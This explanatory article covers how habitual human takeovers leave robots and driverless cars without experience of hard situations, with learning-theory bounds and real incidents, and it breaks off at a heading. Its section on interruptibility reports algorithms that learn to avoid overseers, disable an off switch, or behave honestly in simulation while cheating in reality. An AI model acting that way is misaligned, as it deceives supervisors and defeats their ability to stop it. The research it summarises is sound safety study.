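# AI incompetence in situations where humans habitually take over control

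## What is the problem, and when does it arise?

When people supervise an AI system and regularly take control in difficult situations, the system gets little experience of acting in those situations itself. It may be bad at them, and the weakness stays hidden as long as someone keeps stepping in. The problem can arise with robots, self-driving cars and software agents that operate computers. It starts to matter when supervision is reduced or fails.

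Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along the pavements of a cold city. It mostly drives itself, while an operator in a remote centre watches through its cameras. At icy kerbs the operator habitually takes over, steers the robot down onto the road and up the other side, and then hands control back. This works all winter, until one morning the mobile connection drops just as the robot reaches an icy kerb. The software now has to decide what to do, and although the robot has crossed icy kerbs hundreds of times, the software has almost never been in control when it did.

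This robot is imaginary, but its problems are common. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study of people who work with such robots, lists ice, snow and changes of level among the reasons operators step in. One interviewee described places where the law doesn't allow the robot to cross a road by itself, so the operator has to drive it across. Seven of the 15 interviewees named poor or lost connections as a main obstacle.

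The person in the remote centre is the robot's *overseer*, someone who watches a system and can take control of it, stop it or advise it. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment, including the effects of its earlier actions, so a robot already tilting over the kerb is in a different state from one that stopped short. A *trajectory* is the record of a run, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes as a series of timestamped observations and action commands, sometimes with outcomes and operator interventions attached.

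Training by *imitation* adjusts the policy until its actions match those a person chose in the recorded states. Training by *reward*, also called reinforcement learning, scores the results of actions and makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score can be as simple as 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. Both methods learn from trajectories, so it matters a good deal who was in control during each part.

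### Takeovers, stops and advice

In a *takeover*, the overseer's actions replace the system's for a time. This produces a stretch of human control that starts from whatever state the system had reached. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained robots on precise handling tasks under supervision and sorted the data into four kinds: the operator's full demonstrations, the operator's mid-run corrections, the robot's own successes and the robot's own failures. They point out that if the robot drops an object and the operator picks it up, the correction teaches *recovery*, meaning how to finish the task from a state that has already gone wrong. It does not teach the robot to carry the object without dropping it. To teach that, their operators put everything back in its starting position and demonstrated the whole task.

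The timing of the takeover also affects what the log records. If the delivery operator grabs the controls a metre before the kerb, the log shows a good human descent but not what the robot would have done. Waiting until a wheel slips is riskier but more informative, because the log then includes both the slip and the rescue. The human's actions are not always worth copying, either. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports that even highly skilled operators often move unsteadily or hesitantly just after they take over.

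Poor logging can make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues warn that takeovers can hide a policy's failures unless the log separates human from autonomous control. They want the log to record both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot carried out. They count a run as assisted if a person rescued it, even if the robot finishes it alone.

A *stop* provides much less information. When the overseer presses an emergency button, the run ends and the log gains only a yes-or-no signal, which doesn't show what the system should have done instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how badly a system can learn from such a signal. In a simulated lunar landing, an artificial overseer stopped the craft when it came down too fast near the ground. A training method that aimed only to avoid stops produced a lander that kept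 away from the ground. When the training also kept the policy close to an earlier, partly competent one, the craft learned to land. A delivery robot trained on stops alone could similarly learn to keep away from kerbs.

With *advice*, the system stays in control. In Waymo's driverless taxis, according to *Advice, not control* (2026), the car sends a question, a remote worker answers, and the car's software uses or rejects the answer. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot drive the trucks, and that it records each session from the moment a staff member opens the tool. Such a log can hold the question, the answer and how the vehicle then drove. The system therefore gets experience of driving through the difficult spot, but not of making the judgement it requested help with.

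Advice can be hard to distinguish from takeover. Operators of delivery robots sometimes just send "go" and sometimes draw the exact path on a screen, in which case the operator has made most of the decision. In its reply to Markey, Tesla described mostly advice and small commands, with direct remote driving as a last resort at no more than 10 mph.

### What has to go wrong

The habit of taking over from an AI system causes harm only when three conditions hold together: people intervene mostly in hard states, the system does not learn enough about those states in some other way, and the overseer is later absent, late or wrong.

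*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 200,000 steps as eight people supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks. People stepped in when the robot's progress had recently levelled off or reversed. Its action at each moment, compared with the best one available, scored about the same whether or not people intervened. The study was small and simulated, and people were intervening during training, not in real service. If the pattern holds elsewhere, robots often experience how trouble begins but seldom get to work their own way out of it.

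Suppose instead that the delivery operator took the controls on one trip in ten, picked at random. The robot would cross about nine in ten icy kerbs by itself, and if it was bad at them, people would soon find out. An overseer can get some of the same evidence by occasionally choosing not to intervene. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people would teach a robot, counts deliberate non-intervention as a form of teaching that people use to build independence or to test what the robot has learned.

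The robot might also learn to handle ice without driving on it. Engineers can train it on the operator's recorded descents or let it practise in simulation, and its skill on dry kerbs may carry over to icy ones. *Navigating the Last Mile* suggests a simpler method: saving an operator's detour around a roadblock and giving it to the next robot that arrives there. If any of this works well enough, the robot can cope when it loses its connection to the operator.

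Waymo's letter to Markey hints that driverless cars do improve in this way. The company says its cars now send materially fewer requests for assistance per mile than they used to, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers. But Waymo kept the rates confidential, and Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a better system if failures rise at the same time.

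If a competent overseer were always present and quick to step in, the only cost of the robot's weakness on ice would be the overseer's wages. In experiments by Ankile and colleagues, the robot and operator together completed 98% of supervised runs, and at least 90% in every round, while the policy was still learning. A customer who saw only that figure would have little idea how well the robot worked alone, which the researchers measured in separate tests without intervention.

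However, overseers can fail to help if the connection drops, or help too slowly if many systems need them at once. This happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when dark traffic lights led Waymo's cars to send a surge of confirmation requests to remote staff (Dnistran, 2025, *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*). Companies plan for cases where nobody answers. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull safely off the freeway. But stopping can be the wrong action for the situation. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

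Sometimes the overseer answers promptly but wrongly. The clearest case is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. The car had behaved correctly until the worker replied, so the incident is evidence about the overseer and doesn't show how well the software would have judged the bus alone.

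In a similar case in Chicago two months later, a Coco Robotics delivery robot hit a bus shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). The robot had trouble detecting the shelter's glass in dull light, and its remote operator had chosen a route through the shelter.

### Missing experience and missing skill

A robot may be able to handle a situation in which it has never acted, so lack of experience and lack of competence need separate evidence. An *experience gap* is a set of states that the system would meet if left alone but in which it has seldom or never acted itself. A *competence gap* is measurably worse performance in these difficult states than in ordinary ones. A log of who was in control provides much of the evidence for an experience gap, but someone still has to estimate how often each state would occur under the system's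 own control. Establishing a competence gap requires testing the system.

Many systems do well at things they have never encountered. Gao and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a grasping system that learned from more than 580,000 attempts by seven robot arms. It succeeded 87% of the time on objects that were new to it, and 96% of the time after another 28,000 grasps under its own control. Likewise, a delivery robot that the law forbids to cross roads alone lacks experience of doing so, but it might still be good at it.

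It also happens the other way round. One policy in the experiments of Ankile and colleagues succeeded in 86% of runs, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, even though its training runs had covered the starting positions evenly. A shortage of training runs from the bad positions cannot explain that. Some positions were just harder. (Even starts do not guarantee even practice later in a run, so a smaller experience gap could still be hiding in there.)

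If the delivery robot turns out to be bad at icy kerbs, the operator's habit of taking over is one possible cause and the slipperiness of ice is another. Separating them would require comparing two robots that differ only in how often their operators took over. Such comparisons are hard to make in real service, partly because habitual takeovers prevent anyone from seeing how the robot would have done. Ankile and colleagues observe that people can tell which situations are hard for a policy only after trying the policy in them. An operator who always drives at icy kerbs never finds out whether the robot can now manage them without help.

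People who rarely take control can also lose the skill to do so, even if the machine is flawless. When the machine is incompetent in the same situation, this makes the problem worse, because an out-of-practice overseer is more likely to respond late or wrongly.

Situations that are new to everyone are different because there may not yet be any skill, in people or machines, for handling them. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an article republished by GRASP Lab that delivery robots run into "edge cases" that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. Two days before the Coco crash, a robot from another company, Serve Robotics, went through the glass of a different Chicago bus shelter. Serve's chief executive attributed this to three sensors failing at the same moment. If so, nobody's habit of taking over was to blame. At an icy kerb, by contrast,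 a person knows what to do and has done it many times while the robot was recording, so training could draw on that skill.

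## Why does taking over leave a hole in what the system learns?

When an operator takes the controls at icy kerbs, the delivery robot misses practice both at the kerb and in whatever situations would have followed from its own actions, such as having one wheel hanging over the edge while the other spins. Simple arithmetic shows that the shortage of experience is far worse in these later situations than at the kerb itself.

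### Counting the system's own attempts

Let g(s) be the probability that the human is in control in state s. At an icy kerb g might be 0.95, and on a dry, empty pavement it might be close to 0. What people see the robot do is then a mixture of two policies:

probability of action a in state s = g(s) × h(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) × π(a | s)

Here h(a | s) is the probability that the human would choose action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the system would. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for a "teacher" program that guards a learning "student", where g is always 0 or 1. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies it to a person who takes over from a self-driving car.

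*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an older version, in which the expert takes over from the learner with the same probability in every state. Similarly, the operator who takes the controls on one trip in ten at random reduces the robot's practice evenly. With habitual takeover, g, the probability that the human is in control, is high exactly where the task is hard.

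The *visitation distribution* of a policy, or of a mixture of policies, is how often each state occurs when it is in control. Let m(s) be the number of times the human and the system together reach state s, d(s) the number of times the system would reach it alone, and g(s) the fraction of visits to s in which the human takes over. The system then acts in s itself m(s) × (1 − g(s)) times, whereas without supervision it would have done so d(s) times. Estimating g(s) from a log requires knowing which states triggered the takeovers, which is one reason Gao and colleagues want logs to preserve those states.

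Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips, and 2% of them reach an icy kerb. The operator takes over at 95% of those kerbs and never fails. When the robot acts on its own there, it fails 60% of the time.

| In 10,000 trips | With the operator | With nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach an icy kerb | 200 | 200 |
| Times the robot acts for itself there | 10 | 200 |
| Failures seen | 6 (0.06% of trips) | 120 (1.2% of trips) |

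These numbers are invented, although 95% is plausible. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, suggest 0.95 as the chance that a simulated overseer steps in when the system's action looks clearly worse than the alternative.

The robot is no better on ice than it was, but the number of observed failures is 20 times lower. A batch of 1,000 supervised trips has about a 55% chance of containing none. Even the full 10,000 trips give only a rough estimate of how often the robot fails, because six failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true failure rate from about 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). With 120 failures in 200 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%, but the robot would need 200,000 trips under this operator to make 200 attempts of its own.

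The ten kerbs where the operator held back may not be typical, either. Suppose half the icy kerbs have a thin glaze, on which the robot fails 20% of the time, and half have thick ice, on which it always fails. The average is still 60%. But if the operator can see the difference and holds back only where the ice is thin, the log will contain about two failures in ten attempts. Economists call this problem endogeneity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as choices that correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome. An analyst could correct for it if the log included the thickness of the ice, but the log may well omit it.

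### One step further on

This version of the example ignores the failure rate and adds a second hard state. The robot ends up tilted with a wheel over the edge whenever it acts on its own at an icy kerb, but never when the operator drives it down. The operator takes over in 95% of the tilted cases too.

All 10 of the robot's attempts now lead to the tilt, where it acts for itself 0.5 times on average. With nobody there to take over, it would act for itself 200 times. The shortage has grown from 20-fold to 400-fold, and a third state of this kind would make it 8,000-fold. A robot that has to learn recovery by trying it would get one try at this tilt in about 20,000 trips.

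The operator also gives the robot experience it would never have had alone. At the 60% failure rate given earlier, the robot would have failed at 114 of the 190 kerbs where the operator took over. Those 114 trips now continue past the kerb, with the robot back in control.

This extra experience is not always useful for training. *RaC* (2025), a study of robots learning long tasks, compared letting the robot carry on after a human correction with ending the run there. In simulation, performance improved faster with added data when runs ended after the correction. The researchers hypothesize that the later states, shaped by both the human and the policy, are unlike the ones the policy reaches by itself.

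The pair's overall score mostly reflects the overseer's performance. Xue and colleagues analyse a teacher that steps in whenever the student's action looks too unlike its own. They prove that the pair's total reward stays within a band around the teacher's, and that the band narrows as the teacher intervenes more. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) derives a similar result. In the kerb example, the pair succeeds on 99.94% of trips, almost exactly the rate the operator would achieve without the robot's software.

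### What a fixed record can teach

Learning theorists have a number for this kind of hole. The *concentrability coefficient* of a policy compares how often the policy would produce each combination of state and action with how often that combination appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio:

C = the maximum, over all s and a, of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of the policy's decisions that would be to take action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the corresponding share of the data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses this definition. When C is large, the data contain too little of what the policy would do, which is called poor *coverage*.

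We can compute C for the robot's own policy by treating each trip as a single decision. The robot's usual action on ice would make up 2% of decisions if the robot worked alone, but it makes up only 0.1% of the record, a ratio of 20. The ratio is close to 1 elsewhere, so C is about 20. Including the tilt raises C to 400. If the operator takes over every time (g = 1), the record contains none of the robot's actions on ice, and C is infinite.

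This assumes that the operator and the robot choose different actions on ice. If the operator did what the robot would have done, the record would still contain that action, and C would be close to 1.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give learning guarantees in which the amount of data grows in proportion to C, so a coefficient of 20 calls for 20 times as much data as a coefficient of 1. Their C is stricter because it takes the worst ratio over every possible policy.

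A small amount of data can also mislead. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a choice between one good action, which always scores 1/2, and several poor ones, which score 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the record contains a single try of a poor action and that try succeeded, the action's average is 1, and a method that picks the highest average will choose it. A robot with four lucky successes on ice could go wrong in the same way. The remedy they study is to subtract a penalty from each action's average and make the penalty smaller the more often the action has been tried.

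When C is infinite, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Two worlds might differ only in whether the robot gets down safely or tips over when it takes its usual action on ice. If the operator always takes over, both worlds produce identical records, so nobody can tell from the record alone which world the robot is in. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results like these, concludes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the target policy's coefficient is infinite.

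Rashidinejad and colleagues quantify this for the simplest case, a repeated choice in a single state. When C for the best action is at least 2, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than √(C/N) or 1, whichever is smaller, where N is the number of samples. For any N, a large enough C keeps this limit at 1.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that there are problems with very many states that no efficient method can solve, even when the coefficient C is finite and the learner can represent the right answer.

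### What the operator's corrections supply

So far, the policy with poor coverage is the robot's own policy on ice, which is bad and which nobody wants it to keep. To learn to cross ice, the robot needs a record that covers a good policy. The record covers the operator's policy well, because the operator has crossed 190 of the 200 kerbs. The ratio at the kerb for that policy is 200/190, or about 1.05.

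A system may be able to learn a good policy from data that contain few bad actions, which is a serious objection to the idea that takeovers stop it from learning. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives a two-action example in which the data contain plenty of the good action and little of the bad one. These data cover the full range of policies very poorly, but finding a good policy should still be easy. In several of the settings that Rashidinejad and colleagues study, the error even falls faster when the data come almost entirely from an expert. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, compared with 1/√N for more mixed data. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

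The objection holds only if the operator is good. Xue and colleagues imagine a learning car stuck behind a slow vehicle. Overtaking is the best action, but the car's cautious teacher prefers to follow and takes over every time the car tries to pull out. The record therefore never contains a successful overtaking manoeuvre.

A correction can also be right but come too late to teach the system much. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking is sensible at that point, but the system would do much better to learn how to avoid such situations, and a record of hard braking doesn't show how.

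Even if the operator is perfect, the record leaves out the consequences of the robot's own mistakes. It contains 190 good descents, but very little about how badly a poor one can end or what to do once a wheel has gone over the edge. The robot needs that information unless it copies the operator perfectly.

### Small copying errors can grow

Robots copy demonstrations imperfectly, and a small error can carry them into states that the demonstrations don't cover. There they are more likely to make another error, which takes them even further from what they were shown. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

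Suppose a policy trained on an expert's demonstrations makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, in the states that the expert visits. A task has T steps, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. The first mistake could come at any of the T steps and could spoil up to T steps, so the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, which is the bound that Ross and colleagues state.

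With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound on the expected number of bad steps is 10. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40, because it grows with the square of the length. Ross and colleagues point to examples where the growth is quadratic, so no better bound can hold for every problem.

The growth is slower if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the largest number of bad steps that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound is then uTε, which for u = 3 gives 0.3 bad steps in the same 100-step task. But ε must now be the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method, collects the expert's choices in those states. An operator who always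 grabs the controls a metre before the kerb keeps the robot out of many of those states.

Takeovers are still better in this respect than demonstrations alone, which are the extreme case where g equals 1 in every state. Xue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the states that the human and the system visit together and those the system would visit alone. The bound shrinks as takeovers become rarer, and it gives more weight to takeovers in states where the human and the system would act differently. But the difference can be small overall and still be large in one place. In the kerb example, the operator takes over on only 1.9% of trips, yet the robot loses 95% of its practice on ice.

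Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation need not do as badly as the quadratic bound suggests. They train the copy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. They prove that the copy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert exactly, and the same policy applies at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length after they adjusted the scores for length.

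Much depends on whether the learner can represent the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation in tasks where the learner observes only part of the state. Errors grew strongly with task length under plain imitation and less so under DAgger. The paper tentatively attributes this growth mainly to a learner that can't represent the expert, not to a shortage of data, because Foster and colleagues found little growth in similar tasks when the learner could. A delivery operator who remembers from last week that a certain kerb is worn away would be hard to imitate for the same reason.

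The prospects are worse for machines that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the expert and the learner are both simple policies, errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look harmless. More complex policies can reduce this growth. But if the physical system may be unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that milder results like those of Foster and colleagues don't carry over well to continuous control, although the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used does have continuous actions.

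*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studied policies that plan several actions at a time, and measured whether a small error in an action shrank or grew from each state. States where errors clearly shrank were uncommon, and where the measurement was conclusive, errors often grew. The researchers conclude that ordinary imitation can't be expected to teach recovery reliably, and they recommend deliberately exposing policies to the deviations they must recover from.

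So the operator's 190 descents could teach the robot a good way down, but they give little reason to expect it to cope with the tilt. The 199.5 attempts missing at the tilt matter more than the 190 missing at the kerb, because the operator has repeatedly shown the robot what to do at the kerb.

### Learning from similar states

The concentrability coefficient treats each state as something to learn separately, but neural networks apply what they have learned in one state to others that resemble it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis on learning in environments with very many states, describes some of its own worst-case results as "somewhat pessimistic".

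How far this helps depends on what the states have in common. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) consider problems in which a few hidden states determine everything that matters, though the learner sees a vast number of different images. They show that the best achievable coverage then depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of images. No two icy kerbs look alike on camera, but if only height, slope and grip matter, a few attempts could stand in for thousands. This doesn't help if the operator takes over at *every* icy kerb, because the hidden state is then missing from the system's experience.

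The robot might still work out from other experience what would happen on an icy kerb. It has driven over ice on level pavements and gone down thousands of dry kerbs, so a model that learned how grip and slope affect its wheels might predict an icy descent quite well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studies definitions of coverage based on such predictive models. These definitions are less strict than the ratio above, and under the weakest of them the coefficient can stay finite even though some combinations of state and action are missing from the data. Finite coverage in this weaker sense is one of the "further assumptions" that can make learning possible when the ordinary coefficient is infinite. The assumption may not hold for a particular robot on ice, and an operator who always takes over leaves no attempts against which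 to check the model's predictions.

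## Do learning algorithms ignore the overseer, rely on the overseer or avoid takeovers?

Suppose the delivery robot keeps learning from reward while the operator watches. At an icy kerb, its software can propose a fast descent, which works 40% of the time and scores 1 when it does, or a slow descent, which always works but scores 0.9. The operator lets slow descents go ahead but replaces 95% of the fast ones with a perfect manoeuvre that scores 1.

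What the robot learns depends on which action the algorithm credits. If it credits the action that the software *proposed*, the fast descent scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97 on average, which is higher than the slow descent's score. The robot therefore learns to rely on the operator, and without one it would fail 60% of the time. If the algorithm credits the action that the robot *carried out*, the fast descent scores 0.4 and the robot learns to do something else.

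Takeovers can also reduce the robot's reward, for example if the operator sends it back to the depot each time. Some algorithms then learn to avoid the places where takeovers happen.

### Learning as if nobody will step in

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot earns nothing. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but the interruptions give it a reason to stay indoors.

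Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than as part of the task. Let I(s) be the probability that the overseer calls for an interruption in state s, and θ the probability that the call takes effect. The robot then follows the earlier mixture of the human's policy h and the system's policy π, with g(s) = θ × I(s).

A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any overseer policy h, θ can rise towards 1 on some schedule while π still becomes as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions. The learner has to end up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again.

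In policy documents such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. A system could meet that standard and still learn to depend on its overseer.

Orseau and Armstrong tested their definition on two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step they move the entry towards a target:

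Q-learning's target = r + γ × (the highest entry for the next state)

Sarsa's target = r + γ × (the entry for the action that actually happens in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the operator takes over in the next state, Sarsa's target uses the operator's action, while Q-learning's target uses the best-rated action regardless of who is in control. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not.

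Their counterexample for Sarsa has two places and γ = 0.5. Staying in the first place gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while moving back and forth gives 1 per step. Without interruptions, the total discounted reward is 2 for moving and 1.8 for staying. But in the second place the overseer sometimes forces an action that gives 0. If this happens at least half the time, the total for moving is at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. It then rarely enters the second place, and its total remains 0.2 below what moving would give even if the overseer has left. Avoiding takeovers can therefore create an experience gap by itself.

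A small change fixes Sarsa. The modified algorithm computes its target using a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the overseer imposed.

### The condition that habitual takeover breaks

The proofs for both algorithms require the learner to visit every combination of state and action infinitely often, so θ has to rise gradually. Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting with certainty in some situations can prevent the learner from ever finding the best policy.

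This can be slow under one of their schedules, in which the interruption on the nth visit to a state takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n, and a learner left in control picks a random action with probability 1/√n. Suppose the robot has two possible actions at icy kerbs, and the operator always calls for an interruption and never chooses the action that the robot rates lower. Over 200 icy kerbs, the robot would be in control about 27 times and would try its lower-rated action about 3 times. Over 20,000 kerbs, the figures would be about 281 and 5. Both numbers grow without limit, which is enough for the theorem, but they grow too slowly to be much use to a delivery company.

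The condition still holds in theory when an operator takes over at 95% of icy kerbs, because a robot that runs forever still gets unlimited practice at the rest. It fails if the operator takes over every time. The robot then learns the value of the operator's descent, but the table entries for actions the operator never uses keep their starting values. If one of those values happens to be high, the robot will choose that action the first time it faces an icy kerb alone.

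### Deleting the interrupted runs

A simpler approach discards every run in which someone intervened, so the system learns only from its own work. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

Suppose a risky road gives a reward of 10 half the time and otherwise leads to a jam with a reward of 0, while a safe road always gives 7. The risky road averages 5, so the safe road is better. Now suppose an operator takes over in every jam and the engineers delete those trips from the data. Every remaining trip on the risky road has a reward of 10, so the road appears to average 10 and the software chooses it. More data doesn't help, because the engineers delete the new jams too.

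This can happen even if the operator doesn't catch every jam. If the operator takes over in a fraction q of jams, the surviving trips on the risky road average 5 / (1 − q/2), which exceeds 7 once q passes 4/7, or about 57%. When q is 95%, the road looks worth about 9.5.

Deletion therefore steers the system towards situations where people have to rescue it. Q-learning avoids this bias by keeping the step that led into the jam, but it still needs a sound estimate of the value of being in a jam.

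### Four ways to learn from overridden actions

The standard mathematical model of learning from reward is the *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, rewards, a discount γ and the probability of each next state, and it assumes that the action the policy chooses always happens. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops that assumption. Its *modified-action* version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the system's policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe an overseer who tests the software in simulation before letting it act.

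Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives, which all lead to the same policy when nobody overrides anything.

| What the algorithm estimates or maximises | Example | Treatment of overrides | Once the overseer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | Learns as if there were none | Its policy suits the unsupervised task |
| Value, assuming its own policy's next action | Virtual Sarsa | Learns as if there were none | Its policy suits the unsupervised task |
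| Value, given the next action that happens | Empirical Sarsa | Counts future overrides but not an override of the current action | It may still avoid places where people used to stop it |
| Total reward, however it arises | Evolution strategies | Counts every override, including ones its own policy provokes | Nothing guarantees that its policy works alone |

Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version of the algorithm, and Virtual Sarsa is the repaired one. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour the ones that score best. The results in the first two rows hold only if the learner visits every state and action infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that occasional random exploration no longer guarantees this when an overseer can replace the random action.

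A fully trained Sarsa table can lead a system to avoid its overseer but not to rely on one. The overseer's action in a state has its own entry in the table, and that entry can't be higher than the state's highest entry. An override therefore never makes a state look better than it would be if the system always chose well. Evolution strategies have no such limit, because they credit the system's policy with everything the overseer does.

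Langlois and Everitt's main experiment gives the system a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task honestly scores 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring adds 1 in either place. Before any real action, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which scores −3. In 10% of runs the system ends up in the place it didn't choose, so it experiences both.

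Each algorithm ended up behaving the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat in both simulation and reality, and kept getting caught, scoring about −2.6 per run. Empirical Sarsa chose simulation and cheated there, scoring about 0.6. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality, and scored about 2.7. Langlois and Everitt call the worst-scoring behaviour arguably the most desirable, because it shows the supervisor that something is wrong with the scoring.

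They also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The algorithms that ignored the supervisor also ignored the whisky's effect on their moves, because the model treats both as modified actions.

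Designers can choose which of these an algorithm ignores by changing what it records. If the log held the agent's proposed action instead of the executed one, Q-learning would treat the whisky's effects as part of the world and avoid the whisky. The same change at the icy kerb would make Q-learning rely on the operator's rescues. So Gao and colleagues' advice to log both the proposed and the executed action matters for training as well as for measuring failures.

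### Avoiding the emergency stop without doing the task

Some methods ignore the task's own reward and train the system only to avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues, whose simulated lander learned to stay away from the ground, studied when this works. Their overseer was a program with access to a well-trained expert policy. They started from imperfect copies of the expert policy and compared two methods. The RLIF method of Luo and colleagues gives a penalty of 1 for each stop and no other reward. The second method, which Pronovost and colleagues call RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the starting policy.

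Many different policies can avoid every stop. If the overseer stops the system whenever it departs from the expert's choice, only the expert's behaviour avoids being stopped. But if the overseer stops only one bad action in one state, almost any other behaviour avoids it, including behaviour that never attempts the task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the policies that avoid stops is right for every task, because whichever policy is chosen, another is better under some reward function.

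In most of their experiments, the overseer stopped an action when the expert's estimates rated it worse than the best action by more than a set margin. They also wrote simple rules based on the lander's physics. Three of these rules stopped the craft because of its vertical speed near the ground and differed in how much they overlapped with the expert's own flights. A rule with no overlap would never have stopped the expert, but one with partial or full overlap would have, in which case copying the expert was no longer a way to avoid stops.

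RLIF avoided the ground under all three rules, while RIFT landed. Where the rules overlapped with the expert's behaviour, RIFT descended more slowly than either the expert or the starting policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. A cautious operator who stops even good descents may therefore not prevent learning, provided the robot starts with some knowledge of the task that the stops don't provide. RIFT barely changed the performance of a starting policy that was trained on the stop signal alone and succeeded nearly half the time.

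Late stops did more damage. In tests without the overseer, landers trained with RLIF succeeded 62% of the time when the stops in training had been immediate, but only 1% of the time when they had come 32 steps late. RIFT's success rate stayed at about 99%. A delayed stop often penalises an action unrelated to the mistake. Human reaction times would probably cause the same problem, although this study used no human overseers.

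Even the way the software records a stop can teach an algorithm to avoid stops. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for stops to zero but let the algorithm treat each one as the end of all future reward. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate fell sharply. They fixed this by letting the algorithm estimate the reward that would have followed if the run had continued.

### From tables to neural networks

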